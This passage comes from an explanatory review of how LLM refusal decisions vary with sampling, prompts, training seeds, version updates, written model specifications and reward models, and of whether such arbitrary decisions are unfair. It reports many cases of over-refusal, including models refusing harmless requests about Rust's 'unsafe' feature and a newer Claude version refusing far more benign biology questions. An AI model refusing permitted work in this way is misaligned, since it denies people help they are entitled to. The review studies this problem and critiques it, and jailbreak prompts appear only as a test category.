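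These percentages depend heavily on how Jordan treats replies that the judges dispute, because those replies tend to be the borderline ones. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under different reasonable rules. The most permissive rule puts all six models between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore advises against ranking the models. The results are good evidence that recent models still refuse some harmless requests on one attempt and answer them on another, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

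They also cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Across the full collection of 7,664 requests, which included some harmful ones, a separate classifier run by Anthropic blocked 794 before Opus 5 could finish a reply, and Opus 5 refused 790. A user who gets a refusal may not know which system produced it. Jordan did not test whether the classifier's decisions were consistent.

### How many samples a refusal test needs

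Safety tests often send each request only once. To see how misleading this is, Larsen drew small samples from Llama's 20 answers to each request and checked whether the most common label in the sample matched the most common label among all 20. The labels matched 92.5% of the time with one answer, 95.1% with three, and 97.8% with ten.

The number of answers needed depends on the temperature. When five answers at a fixed temperature set the standard, a single answer matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at 1.0. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and at least five at higher ones. These are minimums because the samples are drawn from the same five answers that set the standard, so using all five guarantees 100% agreement.

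The most common label is also the wrong thing to measure if a single harmful answer would be serious. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it refuses all n attempts is 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing only refusals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 59 | 4.8% |

If a model fails to refuse a request 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 100 attempts all end in refusal, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate for that request is below about 3%.

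In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 answers to each request at each temperature from one small model. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These are averages over requests, so they do not show how much the decisions varied. A model that always failed on 5.5% of requests and never on the others would have the same average as one that failed 5.5% of the time on every request. In a longer account, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater also counts incoherent answers as failures and warns that repeated answers may not be independent. At temperature zero, 100 nearly identical answers provide far less information than 100 independent ones.

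One answer per request gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average refusal rate. A tester with a limited budget who wants only that average will usually learn more from new requests than from repeating old ones. Repeated sampling is needed to find out which requests get inconsistent treatment, or how likely a persistent user is to get a harmful answer.

### Prompt multiplicity

Even with sampling switched off, a developer can change a model's decisions by rewording its instructions. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) proposed the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts give similar overall performance but different individual outputs. This again falls outside the strict definition of predictive multiplicity, because the weights stay the same. But the analogy is close when a developer chooses one set of instructions for all users, because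 a user those instructions disadvantage may get the same result however often they ask, as they would with an unlucky training seed.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured the effect on factual questions. They define ambiguity as the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. One test changed only the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy varied little between orders (the standard deviation was under half a percentage point), but its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of all the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about equally accurate, but its answer changed on only 31.0%.

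Both models did badly on these questions, and a model that is close to guessing will naturally change its answers easily. The study used only multiple-choice questions because free text would have required a judge model, which would make its own errors, so it provides no estimate for refusals. The moderation experiment by Paschalides and colleagues is closer to a test of refusals. Adding a definition of hate speech changed many of a small model's labels but barely changed its score.

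The available evidence on refusals is mostly about averages. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 biology questions with four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's request. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. The larger changes mean that the prompts made those models stricter or more lenient overall, which is not prompt multiplicity. The small range for the Claude models does not rule out prompt multiplicity, because a new system prompt could change which questions the models refuse without changing how many.

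## Refusals that differ between training runs and model versions

If a developer trained the same chatbot twice, the two models might refuse different requests. This would be predictive multiplicity only if the models were equally good. For most classifiers, researchers can check that by comparing error rates, but it is harder to check for refusals because many requests have no agreed correct response.

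### What "equally good" can mean for refusals

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that run on the same model. Both should answer factual questions about an election, but they may need to draw the line between acceptable and manipulative political writing in different places. The researchers regard that line as a choice for whoever deploys the model, so no test can show where it should be.

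The overall refusal rate is the simplest measure, but it doesn't show which requests a model refuses. On the main set of biology questions in the study by Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests overall than Claude Opus 4.6 (65.8% versus 75.0%) but a larger share of the benign research requests (57.9% versus 33.3%).

A better definition uses two rates: over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A model h is then as good as a reference model h₀ if

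harmful compliance(h) ≤ harmful compliance(h₀) + ε₁ and over-refusal(h) ≤ over-refusal(h₀) + ε₂.

Both conditions matter because training can reduce unsafe answers while increasing refusals of harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Its share of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

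This definition still requires someone to label each request as harmful or harmless. It also gives every mistake the same weight, so explaining how to make a weapon counts the same as reproducing a few lines of a copyrighted song. A developer could instead compare how often each model's decisions comply with a written safety policy, which can cover partial help as well as refusals. But if the policy allows either decision on some requests, two models can comply perfectly and still treat those requests differently.

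Models with equal error rates can also refuse different people. Suppose models A and B each receive the same 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Each refuses 10 of the harmless ones and answers 5 of the harmful ones, so both have an over-refusal rate of 10% and a harmful compliance rate of 5%. Model A refuses ten nurses who ask about overdoses, while model B answers the nurses but refuses ten novelists who ask about poisons. If none of the harmful requests they answer are the same, the models conflict on 20 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, or 15% of the total. If they made the same mistakes, their error rates would be unchanged but they would never conflict.

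### Repeating the whole training process

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested how strongly randomness in each stage affects refusals in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

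Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of pretrained models with one billion parameters each. The collection has three models for each of 25 "data recipes", which are bodies of text with their own sources and filtering. The three models differ only in the pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers then gave each of the 75 models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

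Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, and WildGuard labelled the refusals. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The researchers calculated how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means that two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt.

Because sampled answers vary, as Larsen found, even two identical models would not quite reach 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

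corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ ρᵦ),

where r is the measured correlation and ρₐ and ρᵦ show how consistent each model's rates are between one half of its answers and the other, adjusted to the full 20 answers. For one typical pair from different pretraining runs, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

| What differs between the two models | Plain harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
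|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, same data | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.861 | 0.844 | 0.779 |

The study's main figures are for jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal. Agreement was somewhat higher on the plain harmful and benign prompts, which are closer to what most users send. In all three columns, most of the drop in correlation comes from the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well lowers it only a little further. This is surprising because developers choose the data carefully but leave the seed to chance.

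A correlation of 0.811 is still substantial agreement. The models mostly differed in how likely they were to refuse, and complete reversals were rare. For two pretraining runs on the same data, only about 2 in 1,000 jailbreak prompts got an answer at least 90% of the time from one model and at most 10% of the time from the other. On benign prompts, the correlation was 0.867, so one model's refusal rates account for about 75% of the variation in the other's (0.867 squared).

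Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. Models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from different runs, so mistakes by WildGuard do not explain the result.

### Whether the 150 models were equally good

Chang and colleagues did not match the pairs for overall refusal rates, so the correlations do not directly measure predictive multiplicity. The correlations also do not measure differences in strictness. If one model refused every prompt ten percentage points more often than another, their refusal rates would correlate perfectly.

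Twelve models with the same pretraining data differed widely in strictness. They answered between 56.6% and 74.1% of the benign prompts, and between 22.1% and 29.5% of the plain harmful ones.

However, two of the twelve models had nearly identical rates. One, from the second pretraining run, answered 68.8% of the benign prompts and 27.6% of the plain harmful ones. The other, from the third run, answered 68.6% and 27.7%. On the jailbreak prompts, the 16 pairs with one model from each of these runs had an average correlation of 0.790, the lowest for any two of the three runs. The two models with similar rates may agree more closely than that average, but across all 25 data recipes, no two of the 150 models that shared a recipe but came from different pretraining runs correlated above 0.857 on those prompts. The two models therefore very probably differed in which requests they tended to refuse.

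Chance in pretraining also had a large effect on the over-refusal rate. Across the 150 models, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variation in how often a model answered benign prompts, the post-training seed for 16%, and the data recipe for 12%. For plain harmful prompts, the data recipe mattered most, accounting for 62% of the variation. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, but the gap between the pretraining run and the data recipe on benign prompts is large enough to be convincing.

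### Why fixing the seed is not enough

Recording the pretraining seed would not let a developer reproduce a model's refusals. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from these three runs correlated with one another at 0.844 on the jailbreak prompts, only slightly above the 0.814 for models from different seeds. The same-seed runs probably diverged because of rounding differences, the same kind that can change a chatbot's replies at temperature zero. In a separate test, several runs that started from identical weights already had different weights after the first training step.

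The choice of safety examples can matter more than the pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public sources, models with the same pretraining run but different safety examples correlated at only 0.558 on the jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.811 for models with different pretraining runs but the same safety examples. Some of this gap reflects a difference in policy, because the original set included 10,087 refusals of harmless requests and the replacement set included none.

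These models are very small by current standards, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that developers normally use in the final stages. The effect of a new pretraining run was somewhat weaker at one billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, but three sizes are too few to predict the effect in a current chatbot. Larger tests would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of chip time.

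### Seeds in post-training and fine-tuning

Post-training takes much less compute than pretraining, so developers can repeat it more often. In Chang and colleagues' models, a new post-training seed acted much like a change of refusal threshold. It barely changed which prompts the models were most likely to refuse, but it did change how strict they were. Four models from the same pretraining run answered 56.6%, 60.1%, 61.1% and 64.2% of the benign prompts.

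López-Ávila and colleagues found differences of a similar size in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-8B with two seeds on each of three mixtures of refusals and harmless examples, and tested it after each pass through the data, for up to 12 passes. Over-refusal was the least stable measure. The refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest differed by up to 8.0 percentage points between the two seeds, compared with at most 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers on the general safety tests.

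XSTest has only 250 harmless requests, so some of the instability in its results could be noise from the small sample. But the researchers also used 1,539 pairs of political requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request. Refusal rates differed between seeds by up to 6.5 points on the harmless requests and up to 3.1 points on the harmful ones. Both halves were the same size, so a small test set cannot explain why the gap was larger for harmless requests. Two seeds are still very few, and these are the largest differences across about 35 comparisons, so typical differences were smaller.

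These results suggest that when developers compare training methods, a drop of three or four points in over-refusal may be entirely due to the seed. The seed is less likely to explain the larger effects in *Safety for Whom?*. In one comparison, adding harmless members of such pairs to the training data cut refusals of similar requests from 32.9% to 4.2%.

Companies that adapt an existing chatbot face the same uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on about 14,600 harmless instructions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then sent each copy 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models answer far more of these requests in every case, but the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model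 answered 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

That gap means at least 40 of the 440 requests got different decisions from the two copies. The true number could be much higher, because opposite changes cancel out in the average. Some of the gap may come from sampling, since the differences were largest with random sampling. Fraser and colleagues found that the seed can make a model less safe overall, but they report only averages, so their results don't show how often equally safe copies make different decisions.

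### Updates that change individual decisions

Most users encounter a different model when the developer releases a new version. Predictive churn is the share of decisions that change in such an update. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) relates churn to predictive multiplicity by comparing the cases that change in an update with those on which models in the Rashomon set conflict. If the new model belongs to the old model's Rashomon set, churn cannot exceed discrepancy, which is the largest share of decisions that could change if the old model were replaced with another from the set.

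A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

P(new model wrong | old model right).

One example is a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer marked correct in the test, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

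An update can cause negative flips and still raise average accuracy because it also corrects old mistakes. If a model is right on 80 of 100 cases and its successor gets 4 of those wrong but corrects 6 of the old mistakes, accuracy rises to 82% while 10 decisions change. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers an update would break. A developer therefore cannot find all the negative flips by checking only the cases where the old model had low confidence.

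In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured changes of this kind while allowing for sampling noise. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. By Cacioli's test, accuracy improved on 15.3% of the questions and got worse on 12.7%, so it changed on 28% of them even though the average rose by only 2.8 points. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, while accuracy changed on 21.3% of the questions.

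The threshold for counting a question as changed was low. For Qwen, a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough, and chance often produces a difference that large on a question that a model gets right about half the time. But about 84% of the changed Qwen questions (24% of all the test questions) differed by at least four answers out of ten, and the median change was nine out of ten.

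Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that chance could produce as many deteriorations as the Qwen update did. This shuffle seems to test the balance between improvements and deteriorations, not whether answers changed. The shuffled data gave an upper limit of 299 deteriorations, a little over half of the 560 changed questions. Randomly swapping the labels would give about that number even if every change were real.

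Developers who compare only one answer per question can easily misjudge an update. In the Llama comparison, checking a single answer at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes that repeated sampling had found, and a quarter of the changes it flagged could be explained by random variation.

### Refusals before and after an update

For refusals, the equivalent of a negative flip is a harmless request that the old model answered but the new one refuses, or a harmful request that the old model refused but the new one answers. Most comparisons of model versions report only average refusal rates. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

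*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability within model families and concludes that one version represents its family's safety behaviour reasonably well. On one test, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%, and both almost never complied with harmful requests. But the decision could have changed on as few as 2% of the harmless requests, if the newer model refused everything the older one did and a few more, or as many as 15%, if the two models refused entirely different requests.

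In a rare comparison of individual refusals, Weidener and colleagues sent the same 141 biology requests to three versions of Claude Opus. They sent each request five times and took the most common decision. None of the decisions changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were of benign requests, and the refusal rate for benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the highest-risk group, so the stricter version could not improve there. Because every change was towards refusal and the average refusal rate rose sharply, this was a shift in strictness and not churn between equally good models.

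The perfect match between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may also be weak evidence about the models themselves. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) gave safety policy as the reason, and Weidener and colleagues think a filter with a few standard responses may have produced them. If both versions ran behind the same filter, their refusals could match even if the underlying models would have decided differently.

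## Disagreement that comes from the written policy

Two models may refuse different requests because the rules used to train them leave some cases undecided. If a model specification tells a chatbot to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping anyone cause harm, one model may give more weight to the first instruction and another to the second. More training examples labelled under the same rules would not show which model is right.

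### How a document becomes behaviour

A developer writes the principles, has graders judge example answers against them, and trains the model to produce answers that would score well. The graders may be people or language models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, describe several ways to connect the text to the training:

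- In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the written principles, and later uses the same principles to judge its outputs.
- Rule-based rewards break the document into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains profanity, and turn the results into a score.
- Deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason through the safety rules before it answers.

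Anthropic uses its constitution to create training examples and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

When the principles conflict or don't mention the case at hand, the graders have to decide for themselves. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that this gives graders a lot of discretion over which answers rank highest. Training also covers only a sample of possible requests, so the model must extend what it has learned to the rest. Chang and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs did this somewhat differently, even when the recipe was fixed.

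Suppose a specification values both creative freedom and the protection of teenagers, and a user asks for an exciting story about shoplifting. One grader gives the higher score to the story as requested, and another prefers a version in which the thieves get caught. Both graders have followed the specification. The model learns from whichever grader the developer happened to use, or from a mixture of the two.

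### Reward models and refusal styles

People cannot grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer and gives each one a score. The choice of reward model can change how a chatbot handles risky requests. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of conversations with one training algorithm, and changed only the reward model. They then used a tool that proposes short objectives in plain English and finds the weights that best reproduce the reward model's scores:

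score ≈ w₁ × (objective 1) + w₂ × (objective 2) + …

| Reward model | Safety objectives found, with weights | Refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | Less explicit and inappropriate content (0.48) | Leaves out unsuitable content without actively refusing |
| Skywork 3B | Avoid engaging with harmful or sensitive queries (0.37); more refusal and caution on unethical requests (0.12) | Refuses |
| Skywork 1B | More cautious ambiguity on controversial topics (0.37); more safety and ethical disclaimers (0.29) | Hedges |

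The two Skywork models belong to the same family, so a developer who switched to the smaller one to save money might get a chatbot that hedges where the larger one would have refused.

The weights describe what each reward model encouraged and are not refusal rates. Each reward model has its own scale, so 0.37 may not mean the same thing in two rows. The tool's findings also vary from run to run. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues on a reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the tool found a harmful objective, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts, in only 20 of 34 runs. The table's comparison used three runs per reward model, so the broad difference in style is more believable than any single weight.

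*From Decisions to Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2026) lists "reward multiplicity" among the new problems that generative AI brings. Measuring it would require reward models that predict people's preferences about equally well, and Chen and colleagues did not show that these three do.

### Requests that force a choice between two values

Zhang and colleagues tested the written rules by creating requests in which two good principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote a request for each pair, plus versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the two. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

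One example is a request for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Doing the task as given conflicts with the interests of the business. Another is a request for a thrilling story that makes shoplifting by two 14-year-olds look cool, without any moral lesson. In this case, responsible creativity conflicts with moral instruction.

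Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated process then matched every model's answer to a point on the scale. For a request x and a group of models M, the disagreement is

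D(x, M) = max over v in {v₁, v₂} of SD{ rᵢᵛ : i in M },

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score on value v and SD is the standard deviation. In words, the researchers calculated how widely the scores spread on each of the two values and kept the larger figure.

A request counted as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5. For example, D is exactly 1.5 if six of the twelve models score 5 and the other six score 2. A standard deviation cannot be more than half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so those scores must be at least three points apart. The measure is based on which value each answer favours, so two models can disagree strongly by this standard even if neither refuses.

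More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Some of this is unsurprising because the companies want different things from their models. For example, Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models tended to express efficiency. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models is more informative because they share a specification.

### Checking five models against one specification

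Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, chose OpenAI's specification because it was then the only detailed one publicly available. They used the April 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document along with a request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if the majority vote went against it, and "ambiguous" counted as a failure. Each column of the table covers 1,000 requests.

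| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When five very different answers all break the rules, the researchers treat it as a warning about the document, because the rules may be impossible to follow for that request. Such failures were 4.6 times as common on requests where the OpenAI models disagreed as on random requests, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

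However, failures of every kind were more common on these requests. Among requests on which at least one model failed, all five failed on 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones. Much of the increase could therefore come from harder requests rather than any special fault in the rules. On about 95% of the high-disagreement requests, the judges passed at least one model's answer, so by their reading it was usually possible to comply.

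That reading is uncertain. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of answers, compared with the roughly 52% expected by chance at these flagging rates. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa statistic to more than two judges, is (72 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.42, which counts as moderate agreement.

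The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how the judges' labels are combined. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

The researchers examined some of these disputes and attributed most of them to different readings of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because everything in it was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. The specification called for factual accuracy but apparently did not make clear whether an omission could violate that requirement.

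### Unclear rules and clear rules that models break

Some conflicts show that a rule needs rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found repeated clashes between the principle "assume best intentions" and the safety restrictions. When information could help either a researcher or a criminal, and the specification does not list it as restricted, refusing breaks the principle and answering may break the restrictions. Stating which takes priority would give graders and models a rule to follow.

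In other cases the rule is clear. One user asked for a code snippet using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature. Larger models refused, while smaller ones answered. No sensible reading of a safety policy forbids this request, so the larger models were wrong to refuse it, and rewriting the policy might not help.

The policy may also permit several answers. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but all the answers passed. A developer who prefers the more helpful answers would have to say so in the policy, but one who is happy with either kind doesn't need to change it.

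A developer could separate these cases by giving several careful readers the policy and the request, but not the models' answers. If the readers disagree about what the policy requires, its wording is the cause. If they agree that it requires one answer and the models still conflict, the cause is training or sampling. If they agree that it allows either answer, the models' conflicting answers do not violate it.

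Retraining would be a stronger test. The developer could rewrite the rule, relabel the affected examples, and train several copies under the old wording and several under the new one, changing only the seed within each group. If the conflicts mostly disappear under the new wording, the old wording was causing them. If equally good copies keep conflicting on requests that every reader finds clear, that is predictive multiplicity in the strict sense. The developer would need to sample each copy's answers repeatedly, because even a single copy can decide the same request differently each time.

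Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment. The five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) differ in size and training as well as seed. The researchers suggest that models can diverge more under vague rules because those rules give them inconsistent training signals. That is plausible, but a small model and a large one might also diverge because one misinterprets the request.

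Agreement does not prove that a policy is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals broke the specification's commitment to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, while the models seemed to be following its requirement of factual accuracy. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this conflict.

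The same method can't distinguish a dangerous gap in the rules from a trivial one. Two models that differ by three points on how blunt an answer should be can get the same disagreement score as two that differ by three points on a question about dangerous chemistry, but only the chemistry case is urgent.

### Detailed rules or judgment

A developer who finds gaps in a specification can add more rules or rely more on the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes these as the two broad approaches to guiding a model. Anthropic leans towards judgment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that, to cope with new situations, models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

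Claude's constitution contains firm rules, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that the document also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples.

OpenAI started from more detailed rules and intended the "Stay in bounds" section of an earlier Model Spec to cover every reason for a refusal. The clashes that Zhang and colleagues found over unlisted risks suggest that this is hard to do. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their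 instructions do not address.

The revision kept much of the old structure. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command that sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz still sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.

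Detailed rules make it easier to judge answers consistently. Two graders are more likely to agree on whether an answer contains instructions for making a listed poison than on whether it shows enough care. Testers can also identify mistakes more easily, because they can point to the rule the model broke. But more rules create more chances for conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and fifty rules form 1,225. A ranking such as OpenAI's chain of command resolves many of these conflicts, but not those between two rules of the same rank.

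Examples can help where general wording fails, if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. This is a serious weakness if the aim is consistency, because graders already agree on the easy cases. The requests that Zhang and colleagues' judges disagreed on would make better examples.

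The case for judgment is that a model which understands the purpose of a rule can treat similar requests alike even when the rule's wording separates them. A list of forbidden chemicals might stop a model from discussing one poison but not another that is just as dangerous. A model that understood the reason for the list would be cautious about both. It would also have less reason to refuse a Rust programmer's request because it contains the word "unsafe".

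A policy that relies on judgment, however, leaves more for each trained copy to work out. The new Model Spec allows GPT, when appropriate, to point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. Two copies could both follow the document even if one raises this point before sending a user's blunt complaint to a landlord and the other sends it without comment.

Mahajan and colleagues give another reason for caution. They asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values and allowed them to answer that it depends or that the two are equal. Each model gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. That may be sensible when the question is abstract, but it means that many models did not express a firm ranking that their judgment could draw on.

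The researchers also put each model's expressed ranking of 16 values in its instructions before a series of dilemmas. A few models then made choices that fitted their ranking better, but many did worse, including the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values, but only about 4% with six values based on OpenAI's Model Spec. These tests changed only the prompt, and training on a constitution could work much better. Still, the results suggest that giving a model a list of priorities is not enough to make it apply them.

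Neither a rule-based nor a principle-based document removes the gap between what is written and how the model behaves. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so some of their conflicts would remain even if every sentence in the Spec were clear. A fair comparison would require training copies of one base model on each type of document, with several seeds for each, and counting the conflicts on requests that neither document mentions.

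## Whether arbitrary decisions are unfair

People call a decision arbitrary when nobody can give a good reason for it. Predictive multiplicity seems to produce such decisions. If the removal of a post depends on the training seed, the platform can hardly give the seed as its reason. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a removal wrongs the person who wrote the post. The answer depends largely on what that person loses and whether they can get it elsewhere.

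### The human-rights argument

Gomez and colleagues base their argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary for an aim such as protecting public order or other people's rights. The researchers read this together with Article 14, on fair hearings, and conclude that any limit on speech must follow rules, be impartial and be open to challenge.

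The coin-flipping judge in their comparison would fail all of these requirements. Gomez and colleagues think a classifier also fails them if its label depends on the seed, because the seed has nothing to do with any rule about speech and the conflicts affect some groups' content more than others'. Nobody can challenge the role of chance either, because people who see only the deployed model cannot detect it. They add that the violation occurs even when the removal is legally correct, because the fault lies in how the decision was made.

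The covenant mainly binds states, as Gomez and colleagues concede. Its principles apply to companies indirectly, through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act.

A harder problem for the argument is that a deployed classifier applies the same rule to everyone, and chance only determined which rule. A government that sets a speed limit of 50 instead of 52 has also picked one of several equally good rules, and drivers have no grounds for complaint. But nobody can read a classifier's decision boundary the way drivers read a speed limit, so the only rule users can follow is the platform's written policy.

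If a post clearly breaks the policy, the platform can justify removing it without mentioning the seed, which weakens the claim that even a correct removal is a violation. If the policy clearly allows the post, removing it is a mistake that the author could complain about whatever the cause. The human-rights argument is strongest where the policy doesn't settle whether the post is allowed, because the seed then decides the outcome.

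Human decisions also involve chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) notes that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and even with their own past decisions on similar cases. A strict ban on chance would therefore also rule out ordinary courts. But judges at least give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

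### Whether anyone is owed a good reason

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone by itself. They considered several meanings of "arbitrary" as applied to employers and lenders. If it means unpredictable, applicants would prefer more predictable employers but have no general right to them. If it means unconstrained by rules, the complaint hardly fits an algorithm, which is a set of rules.

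Calling a decision arbitrary most plausibly means that it serves the decision maker's own aims badly. For example, a lender that wants to make a profit might use a tool that turns away good customers. This is foolish, but Creel and Hellman see no reason why the lender owes it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. The same applies to an employer who interviews only people who enjoy puns. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for decisions that violate some other right, such as the right not to face racial discrimination, and for employers who announce one set of criteria and then use another.

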